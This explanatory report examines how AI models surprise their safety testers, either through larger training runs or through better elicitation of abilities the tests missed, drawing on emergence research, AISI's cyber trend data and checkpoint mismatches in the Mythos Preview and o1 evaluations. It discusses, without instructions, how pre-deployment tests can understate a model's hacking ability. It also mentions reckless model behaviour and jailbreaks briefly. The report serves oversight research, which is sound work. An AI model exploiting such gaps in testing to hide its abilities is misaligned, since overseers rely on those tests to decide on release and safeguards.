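# Unexpected AI abilities after safety testing: larger training runs versus abilities the tests missed

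## What are the two ways a tested AI model can surprise its testers?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. These tests, called pre-deployment evaluations, help companies decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. Sometimes an ability that matters to that decision is discovered only after a test suggested that it was absent or weaker. This report calls this a post-evaluation capability surprise.

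A model's abilities can surprise its testers in two ways. The developer may train a larger model that can do things its predecessors could not and that nobody had forecast. Or someone may find a better way to use a model the developer has already tested, and get more out of it than the testers did. The two look similar from the outside, because in both cases AI can do something that it apparently could not do last year. But the first is a mistake in forecasting and the second is a mistake in testing, and people notice them at different times.

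### How developers build, test and release a model

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into stages. In the pre-training stage, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

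Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests a threshold of 10^26 operations as one simple way to decide which models regulators should worry about, and estimates that this much compute would cost roughly $100 million or more.

In post-training, which comes next, the developer may fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Training then stops. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that the freeze is easy to miss. Today's large language models do not learn from their conversations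 with users, so unless the developer updates a released model, any change in what it can do has to come from outside its parameters.

A person uses the model by writing a request, called a prompt, and the model generates tokens in reply. Inference compute is the computation needed to produce that reply. "Reasoning" models use more of it because they write out intermediate steps before answering. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it take repeated steps, manage memory and use tools such as a web browser. An agent is a model that pursues a goal inside a scaffold.

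Testers often rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For dangerous abilities they add red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke the harmful behaviour. Many developers tie the results to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their own policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe these policies as built on "if-then commitments". For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices create and deploy a biological or chemical weapon, the developer adds security measures, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025. A cautious developer keeps a safety margin below the threshold to allow for errors in the test and for later gains in ability.

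A company that offers its model through a website or a programming interface keeps the parameters on machines it controls, so it can monitor how people use the model and can withdraw it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, and the developer cannot take them back.

### Capability as a function of model and setup

A model's test score depends on the prompt, the tools, the scaffold, the number of tokens it may use and any fine-tuning the testers do first, so a model has no single level of ability. Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance from a model by these means. We can therefore write capability as C(M, E), the score of model M under elicitation effort E.

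*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes a similar recommendation, that evaluators test the deployed configuration rather than the bare model. Its example comes from medicine. In a randomised trial in 2024, physicians with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than a control group with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 on its own beat the control group by 16 points. A follow-up trial used the same cases and scoring, but the clinician and the model each assessed the case independently, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Clinicians reached 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources. These scores are for a doctor and a model together, so they are not a clean measure of C(M, E). But M was the same in both trials, and someone who had seen only the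 first would have concluded that access to the model hardly helps.

Fine-tuning fits the notation less well because it changes the parameters and so, in a literal sense, the model. Anderljung and colleagues nonetheless list it with prompting and tools as something users can do to a released model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, classify training by its purpose. They treat the developer's standard post-training as part of the model and a later fine-tune for a narrow use as an enhancement of it. Under that convention, a user's fine-tune is part of E. A new training run by the developer, or an update to the released parameters, gives a new M.

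With this in hand, the two kinds of surprise are easy to write down:

- Elicitation surprise = C(M, E later) − C(M, E at test)
- Scale surprise = C(M′, E at test) − the score for M′ that earlier models had led people to predict

M′ is a new and larger model. An elicitation surprise is a measurement error, in which testers underestimated the abilities of the model they tested. It is closely related to the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model did in a test and what better methods can get the same model to do. The gap may go unnoticed for years, and the surprise comes when someone closes part of it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, traces the idea to the evaluation group Apollo Research, which used the name "evals gap" for the observation that models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with a better setup.

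A scale surprise is a forecast error, because people formed their expectation before M′ existed and could be measured. If M′ scores far above M but everyone predicted the improvement, the scale surprise is zero. The surprising case is called scale-driven emergence, in which an ability is missing from smaller training runs and appears in larger ones, and the smaller runs' results did not predict when it would appear. Researchers dispute how often this happens and how much of it results from the way they score the tests.

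### A worked case

Suppose a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 30% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark. Two small models have scored 4% and 7%. The next model, M, scores 10% in its pre-deployment evaluation, and the developer releases it with ordinary protections. A year later, outside programmers give M a better scaffold and better tools, and it scores 35%. Meanwhile, the developer has trained a larger successor, M′. Its staff expected M′ to score 13%, based on the linear trend in the earlier scores, but it scores 35% under the original test setup.

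| Moment | What testers of M had | What testers of M′ had |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | A rough forecast | A forecast of 13% |
| Test, before release | A score of 10% | A score of 35% |
| A year after release | A score of 35%, with better tools | Unknown until someone tries |

The elicitation surprise is 35 − 10 = 25 points. The scale surprise is smaller, at 35 − 13 = 22 points, because the forecast had already allowed for some improvement. The two surprises are close in size, and both models end up at the same score, on the same side of the threshold.

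The two cases differ in what the testers knew when they decided whether to release the model. The testers of M′ had already measured 35%, so they knew their forecast was wrong and could hold the model back or add safeguards before customers used it. The testers of M had a reassuring result of 10%, and learned that it was wrong only after the model had been in use for a year. A decent test before release reveals an error in the forecast, but an error in the test itself stays hidden until somebody runs a better test.

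Part of the 25 points may come from methods M's testers could have used but didn't, and part from methods nobody had yet invented. More effort would have recovered only the first part. Either way, 10% was too low an estimate for the release decision, which concerned what people would be able to do with M over the whole time it was available. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers stop trying to find the absolute limit of a model's abilities and instead ask what an actor with given resources could elicit over a given timespan.

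The successor's test result can also understate its abilities, because its 35% is only C(M′, E at test) and the new tools work on M′ too. Suppose they raise its score to 70%. The total rise from M in its original test to M′ with the new tools is then 60 points, which can be divided in two ways. If the analyst counts the change of model first, scale accounts for 25 points and tools for 35; counting the tools first reverses the figures. The 10-point difference comes from combining the two changes, and is credited to whichever is counted second. Real releases often change the model and the setup together, so a headline comparison of "last year's AI" with "this year's" usually doesn't show how much each change contributed.

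The compute-equivalent gain puts the two sources on a common scale by expressing the benefit of tools as the increase in training compute that would raise the score by the same amount. If M′ took ten times as much training compute as M, and M with tools matches the score M′ gets without them, then the tools' compute-equivalent gain on this benchmark is about tenfold.

### One problem or two?

The best-known discussion of these surprises, by Anderljung and colleagues, groups both kinds under what they call the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. A model may gain or already have a dangerous ability that nobody predicted or noticed, either during development or once it is in use. This is one of three features they name that make advanced AI hard to regulate. The other two are that it is difficult to keep deployed models from causing harm and that models spread quickly through copying, theft or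 open release.

They argue that a model's loss, roughly its error rate on the task it trains on, falls smoothly and predictably as developers add compute, parameters and data, but that individual skills are less predictable. Their examples of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. They add that nobody can test exhaustively for everything a general-purpose model might be good at.

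Then they turn to what users do with a model after release, and list five techniques known at the time:

- fine-tuning on data for a particular task, such as labelled examples of propaganda for a propaganda detector
- chain-of-thought prompting, which can be as simple as adding "Let's think step by step" to a question
- external tools, such as a calculator or a search engine
- automated prompt engineering, in which a language model writes and searches through prompts to find ones that work better
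- foundation model programs, meaning standard ways to build a model into larger software, such as the LangChain framework

They compare the model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools available. Schuett (2023) restates the problem in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describing abilities that emerge sharply with scale, abilities that people discover long after release (a "capability overhang"), and abilities that are deliberately enhanced by fine-tuning or tools.

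Developers now train step-by-step reasoning into their models, and Goemans and colleagues consider standard tool use and prompting so widespread that they no longer change the safety assessment. These methods used to belong to E later but are now part of E at test. The newer sources of surprise, according to Goemans and colleagues, are heavy use of inference compute, elaborate scaffolds with many agents, and restricted assets such as classified data that the original testers never had. One of their examples is Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to find a zero-day, a software flaw previously unknown to the people who could fix it.

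A regulator deciding whether to act can reasonably group the two kinds of surprise together, since dangerous abilities appear without warning in both. The grouping is less useful for choosing safeguards, and Anderljung and colleagues recommend different ones for each kind. For enhancements after release, they propose repeating a light version of the risk assessment on deployed models, perhaps every three months, with the new techniques included, and keeping the ability to withdraw a model at short notice. For surprises from scale, they propose using small-scale experiments to predict a model's abilities before training it, and avoiding large jumps in capability, possibly by limiting training compute to a multiple of that used for the largest model known to be safe. In the worked case, rechecking M every quarter would have caught the effect of the new tools but given no warning about M′. A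 limit on the jump in training compute might have prevented the surprise from M′ but would not have stopped M from reaching 35%.

The two surprises also differ in who can cause them. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can produce a scale surprise and a regulator knows roughly where to look. A scaffold is cheap by comparison, and anyone can copy it once the method is public. If M is an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it when a scaffold shows that the tests underestimated its abilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accordingly lists both planned increases in model size and the reversibility of a deployment among the factors that affect when a developer needs to test.

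Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that elicitation is given too much weight, because the underlying model still limits what any scaffold or computing budget can achieve. In the notation, C(M, E) has a ceiling that depends on M, and better tools only move a model towards it. Big Sleep and other well-known agent systems did run on models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept that the underlying model matters, but reply that as the level of ability within easy reach rises, more people can do dangerous things, even if the most advanced models still set the upper limit. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. A ceiling can reassure the developer of M only if someone can estimate it, and a score of 10% under one setup does not provide that estimate.

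## Do new abilities appear suddenly as training runs get larger?

Predictions about larger models usually start from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller training runs that describe how loss falls smoothly as training runs get larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, cite curves that hold over more than seven orders of magnitude, but they focus on tasks where scores don't improve smoothly. They require only that smaller models lack an ability and larger ones have it to call it emergent, and they infer from this that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. The score on such a task stays near the level of random guessing as training compute increases, then rises well above it after some point.

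Many of their cases use few-shot prompts, which show the model a few solved examples before the question and involve no further training. One is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. The score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations, in the 13-billion-parameter version. Google's LaMDA did the same at about 10^23 operations. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives figures for three-digit addition alone: 1% correct at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. So the ability "appears" at a score of 8%, and most of the rise comes after that. GPT-3 had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so these figures can't show how steep the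 rise was.

Word in Context, a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is harder to forecast. Guessing gets half the questions right. The largest GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10^23 operations, did no better than that when the prompt gave it one example, and neither did DeepMind's Chinchilla, at about 5 × 10^23. GPT-3's developers suspected the model failed because it reads text in one direction only, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google's later model PaLM also reads in one direction, but with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 operations it scored clearly above chance. GPT-3's developers knew their model best and their explanation was sensible, but the task needed about eight times as much compute rather than a model that reads in both directions.

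Wei and colleagues don't treat these thresholds as fixed. For instance, better training data can make an ability appear at a smaller size. Apart from the few-shot cases, they also use "emergent" for prompting and fine-tuning methods that help only above a certain size.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

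- Loss per token = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative
- Chance of getting one token right: p = exp(−loss)
- Chance of getting all k tokens of an answer right ≈ p^k

The last line assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Nothing in this model is sudden. But if the scoring rule gives credit only when the whole answer is right, the score depends on p^k, and for a long answer that quantity stays near zero until p is quite high. Take a task with ten steps that must all be right:

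| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

Between the first two rows, accuracy per step rises by 30 points, but the score on the whole task rises by only 11. A further 15-point rise in accuracy per step then raises the whole-task score by 49 points. Someone who looked only at the last column would report that the ability appeared suddenly, even though the middle column shows the same models improving steadily.

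Small tests make new abilities seem to appear more suddenly than they do. A model that solves the whole task 0.1% of the time will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, and its testers will probably record that it can't do the task.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. Accuracy on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens are wrong, they found a steady improvement. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model had above-chance accuracy. They also examined the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of these appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the target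 exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

This is a strong result about many of the published graphs. As Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, the independence assumption is false, because a model that has learned to carry will tend to get several digits right together. The approximation still reproduces the general shape of the curves.

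### Jumps that partial credit does not remove

Wei answered in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that for many tasks people want the exact answer. If someone asks for 15 + 23, 37 is closer than −2.591, but neither is useful. The same is true of much of what safety tests look for. A ten-step attack on a network fails if the attacker completes only nine steps, unless a person can supply the missing one. The scores in the last column of the table do jump, and that column is often the right one to use for a release decision.

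The middle column could still serve as an early warning if testers could use it to predict when the last column will rise. Wei accepts that this would be very significant but had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do it. He and his colleagues found that loss on six emergent tasks improved in small models whose accuracy was still flat, but this did not let them predict the model size at which accuracy would start to rise sharply. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly objected in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which scores will improve abruptly or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

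Berti and colleagues also criticize the substitute score, token edit distance. They point out that if a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, the score counts one wrong token, though the sum is off by 7,000. They add that Schaeffer and colleagues plot the results of their larger test on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks gradual.

The metric argument doesn't explain every jump on multiple-choice tasks. These tasks have no chain of steps to multiply together, but all-or-nothing scoring can still produce a jump, since a tiny shift in probability from one option to another can turn a wrong answer into a right one. A continuous score should remove such a jump, but it doesn't always. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters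 and tested them at regular intervals during training on twelve tasks. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and school mathematics in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. On the two exam benchmarks, Du and colleagues also used a continuous score, the probability that the models gave to the right option, and improvement began at the same loss.

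Scores climbed gradually, rather than leaping, once loss passed the threshold of 2.2, but a forecaster still could not have predicted where the climb would begin. Loss is predictable, so a developer could say when a planned model would reach 2.2, but would have had no way to know that this value mattered until some model had already passed it.

Some evidence goes against sudden jumps. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two sets of public leaderboard results, covering 1,186 and 4,569 models. Sun and Wang found no sharp transitions across twelve benchmarks, though the curves were wavy and sometimes fell. However, a curve fitted through thousands of models with different training recipes would smooth out jumps in individual model families, so the analysis doesn't rule out such jumps.

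### Identical runs that end differently

Most graphs in this debate show a single training run at each size. A run starts with random parameter values and processes its data in a random order, both fixed by a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained the same small models with many different seeds, using 200 per size for an addition task. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on adding 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't, with few in between.

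As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, while the share of successful runs and the average score rose much more gradually. A researcher who trained one model per size could therefore get a sudden jump or a fairly straight line, depending on the random seeds. Runs still split into successes and failures when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous error score, so harsh scoring wasn't the cause. No run succeeded below a minimum size, but some did just above it. This abrupt change came well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

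The researchers could not afford to train large models from scratch hundreds of times, so they took Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model, reset part of its final layers at random, and trained it further on news text mixed with exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. They repeated this with 80 random seeds. With 10% exam questions in the mix, the version with half a billion parameters split into runs that scored near zero and runs that scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around 25% or higher. So the split was mainly between models that had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, a modest ability, and models that hadn't. It is not known whether a leading developer's training runs would split in the same way.

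If new abilities do appear suddenly, a forecast that gives one score for a training run can mislead even when it is right on average. If 30% of runs at some size learn a skill and score 80%, while the rest score 2%, the average is about 25%, but no run will score close to that. A useful forecast would give a 30% chance of a high score. A leading developer usually trains only one model at its largest size, so it can't observe the other outcomes. If that model fails to learn the skill, that is little reassurance that the next run of the same size, by that developer or a competitor, will fail too.

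### A smooth curve and a correct forecast

People who argue about sudden jumps often confuse whether a curve is smooth with whether anyone could have predicted its next point. In the hacking benchmark example, a smooth curve passes through all four scores, including the 35% that surprised the staff. They could not have used that curve to predict the fourth score, because many other smooth curves fitted the first three equally well. Conversely, someone who knew that a task had ten steps and that accuracy per step was about to rise from 0.8 to 0.95 could have predicted the jump from 11% to 60%.

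A small error in the second forecaster's per-step estimate would cause a large error in the prediction for the whole task. If they had expected a success rate of 0.90 per step instead of 0.95, they would have predicted 35% for the whole task, which is about 25 percentage points too low.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models and found another reason performance is hard to predict, which lies in how multiple-choice scores are calculated. For about 90% of the questions in one science benchmark, the log-probability that a model gave to the right answer was strongly correlated with training compute. When they measured that probability relative to the other listed options, the share fell to 40%, and other benchmarks showed similar patterns. This happens because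 the probabilities of the wrong options also change as models get larger. A small model might give the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the best wrong one 0.01, while a larger model might give them 0.06 and 0.07. The right answer has become three times as likely, but the model now gets the question wrong. The Brier score, a continuous measure that the 2023 paper had used to make jumps disappear, did not restore the correlation, which shows that a score can smooth a curve without making it easier to predict.

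### How well forecasts have done

The most encouraging results come from developers who control every run. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained a series of models at Apple and fitted a simple formula to their benchmark accuracy Q as a function of training compute C:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

They fitted the constants A and α separately for each benchmark. The curve is S-shaped, so it can bend upwards before it levels off. From runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations, they predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Their average error across twelve benchmarks was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. But they fitted the formula only to runs that already scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were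 too noisy. They would therefore have no data to fit for an ability that no small model yet shows. Their largest runs are also about 2,500 times smaller than the threshold of 10^26 operations that Anderljung and colleagues suggested.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved in the regular way that forecasters assume. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, were very noisy, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. Whether progress was regular could also depend on the experimental setup. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, progress was irregular in one research group's experiments and regular in another's, which used different models and a different question format.

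The two results are compatible. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight-line relationship between performance and a transformed measure of loss, while Krajewski and colleagues allowed an S-curve, used one training recipe throughout and left out the near-chance scores. The original study of the 46 tasks, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues' *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), had predicted average scores accurately but individual tasks far less well. This is a concern for safety because a capability threshold usually involves one ability, not an average over dozens.

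*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tries to overcome the lack of signal in small models by measuring how well a model predicts each token of a written expert solution, for instance how often the expert's next token is among its top five guesses. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict parts of someone else's solution, and it may get better at this as training goes on. For one open model with 7 billion parameters, Patel and colleagues used the early part of training to predict accuracy at the end, after about 18 times as much computation. Their average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from compute. This is the kind of evidence that Wei said was missing, but it covers only one training run and ten fairly easy multiple-choice tasks, and this measure gave the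 best forecast on only five of them. Patel and colleagues haven't tested it on agents, which account for much of the concern about dangerous abilities.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead estimate how well a model can score after post-training, given the amount of compute used in pre-training. They use the scores of thousands of models to draw a "capability boundary", a curve that 98% of models should fall below. At 10^24 operations, for example, the boundary is 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems. They drew boundaries from older models and checked them against newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the boundary kept rising, so newer models could reach higher scores with the same amount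 of compute. They checked only amounts of compute that the older models had already covered, so their results show how well forecasts hold up over time but give no direct evidence about a model larger than any before it.

All of these methods predict one model from others or from the general trend of its scores. Another approach is to look inside a run for signs that an ability is about to appear, which could also account for differences between seeds. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny language models that differed only in their seed and studied induction, here meaning the ability to continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Induction depends on a simpler component that forms earlier and looks back at the preceding token. By watching for this component, Howe could forecast when each model would acquire induction, typically 975 training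 steps ahead, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on new models. Induction appeared within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

Howe also built a language in which the early component was useful for other reasons, and trained ten models on it that could not acquire induction. The simple rule gave a false alarm on all ten, but a rule that also required early signs of copying behaviour gave none. The work is careful, but the models were very small and the method depends on knowing which component comes first. A developer who wanted the same warning about hacking would have to find the equivalent component for hacking, if there is one.

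### The break in AISI's cyber trend

For dangerous abilities in leading models, forecasters mostly have to rely on trends over time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The earlier figure implies that the length grows nearly threefold in a year, and the later one nearly sixfold.

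Then two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI had checked how much its February estimate depended on any single model, and leaving one out gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That is a good test of how well a curve describes past models, but it could not show whether the next two would follow the curve. AISI had warned that its curve was neither a prediction nor a law, and it could not tell whether the new results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

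AISI also couldn't measure the size of the miss precisely. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. The set had no harder tasks, so AISI could not establish where the models would begin to fail.

AISI used the same simple scaffold and the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per task throughout, so better tools at test time don't explain the break from the trend. The models had improved faster than the trend implied. It is harder to say whether larger training runs were responsible, because AISI plots results against time, not training compute. A later version of Mythos Preview also did better than the one AISI had first tested, and completed a simulated network attack that no model had finished before. AISI commented that a jump in ability doesn't always need a new model release.

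## When would a sudden jump in ability get past safety tests?

AISI did not foresee how far Claude Mythos Preview would exceed its trend, but it found out by testing the model. A jump can embarrass every forecaster and still do no damage to a testing programme, for the following reasons:

1. A scale jump happens while the developer is training the model. Once training stops, the new ability is already in the parameters.
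2. The developer tests the finished model for that ability before anyone can use it to cause harm.
3. The test draws out what the model can do.
4. The developer therefore learns of the ability in time to hold the model back or add safeguards.

An ability that appeared suddenly and one that grew steadily for a year look the same to someone testing the finished model, so the smoothness of the curve and the quality of the forecast don't matter here. If the argument is right, sudden jumps from scaling get past safety tests mainly when developers leave out a test or run it at the wrong time. Developers can fix these problems without learning to predict new abilities.

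### How testing caught the jump in Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes a second break from trend. Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index of general ability and fitted straight lines to its models' scores over time. The line became 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, depending on where the analysts placed the bend. The estimate is rough, partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well.

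Anthropic staff saw early signs during training that the model would be very strong. They released a first version internally on 24 February 2026, and their tests showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small group of organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restrict them to cybersecurity work.

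The trend forecast wrongly, but testing still changed the release decision. This is good evidence for the argument, although it comes from one company that was looking hard for this particular ability. The evidence is also less clear-cut because the model that outsiders tested first differed slightly from the one Anthropic's partners received.

### Testing one version and releasing another

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints or snapshots, which can differ in ability. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that an early checkpoint of the model solved 73% of expert-level "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had solved any task at that level before April 2025.

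AISI also used two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an attacker must work through from start to finish. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. The early checkpoint was the first model to complete it, and averaged 22 steps per attempt against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It failed on "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the office-computing part, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI later received a newer checkpoint and ran the ranges again.

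| Cyber range | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Never completed | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts is a small sample. If both checkpoints had the same 45% chance of finishing The Last Ones, their totals would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result and other benchmarks make luck a less likely explanation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen of those other benchmarks into an index of hacking ability. It put the later checkpoint about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, and the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5. On those figures, about four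 months of ordinary progress separated two checkpoints of the same model.

The cause of the gain is harder to identify. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in both rounds, so a larger token budget doesn't explain it. AISI describes the second model only as a newer checkpoint. Anthropic reports that it adjusted training at several points to curb reckless behaviour, which may or may not have contributed to the stronger hacking results.

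According to Epoch AI, partners received the later version on 7 April. AISI, the British government's testing body, obtained it only after publishing its first results, so it tested the released version when partners were already using it. In its system card, Anthropic had also cited outside tests of an early checkpoint and treated a failure on an industrial range as evidence of a limit on how much the model had improved. The description of that range fits Cooling Tower, which the released version later completed.

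The consequences were small, since Anthropic ran most of its own tests on the final checkpoint and few people had access to the model. But the mismatch arose because slow tests and last-minute training happen in the same weeks, and that will recur. Anthropic ran its expert red-teaming in biology on an earlier checkpoint because that work takes longer. It then compared the two versions' scores on quick automated tests and concluded that their dangerous abilities were similar. This shortcut is sensible if the quick tests are hard enough, but if both versions score near the maximum, the comparison can't reveal a difference.

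A dispute over OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was about the same problem. OpenAI (2024) published a system card with the model on 5 December 2024, and readers noticed that o1 did worse on some tests than its preview version. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run the tests for dangerous abilities on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that OpenAI was supposed to be checking whether o1 was safe to release, but had published results for a weaker model under o1's name.

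On 19 December OpenAI added a section to the o1 system card explaining which version of the model each set of tests had used. It had tested refusals and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) on the released version. Outside red-teaming and the tests for dangerous abilities had used a "near-final" checkpoint. The company described the later changes as incremental improvements in following formats and instructions, and judged that the earlier results still applied. Two days before adding the section, it had also launched an improved o1, which the card did not cover.

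Part of the card was about o1, so the title of Mowshowitz's post is too strong, but his main complaint stands. OpenAI's defence assumes that following instructions better adds little to dangerous ability, which is doubtful for a model working as an agent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested o1 as an agent. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including failures to use the supplied tools correctly. A model that follows formats better would presumably make fewer such mistakes. OpenAI could have settled the matter by rerunning a sample of the agent tasks on the released version.

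### Growth between tests

A developer that tests on a fixed schedule can train and use several new versions between one round and the next. How much this matters depends on how fast abilities grow. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the same kind of measure as AISI's length of hacking tasks, but METR sets it at a 50% success rate instead of 80%. If the doubling time is T, then over t months the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/T). For six months:

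2^(6/3.6) = 2^1.67 ≈ 3.2

A developer whose best model could do 10-hour tasks when tested in January should expect to have one that can do 32-hour tasks by July. The last column below shows how the answer changes if the doubling time is 10% longer or shorter.

| Months without a test | Growth with a 3.6-month doubling time | Growth if the estimate is off by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
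| 3 | 1.8 times | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| 6 | 3.2 times | 2.9 to 3.6 times |
| 12 | 10 times | 8 to 13 times |

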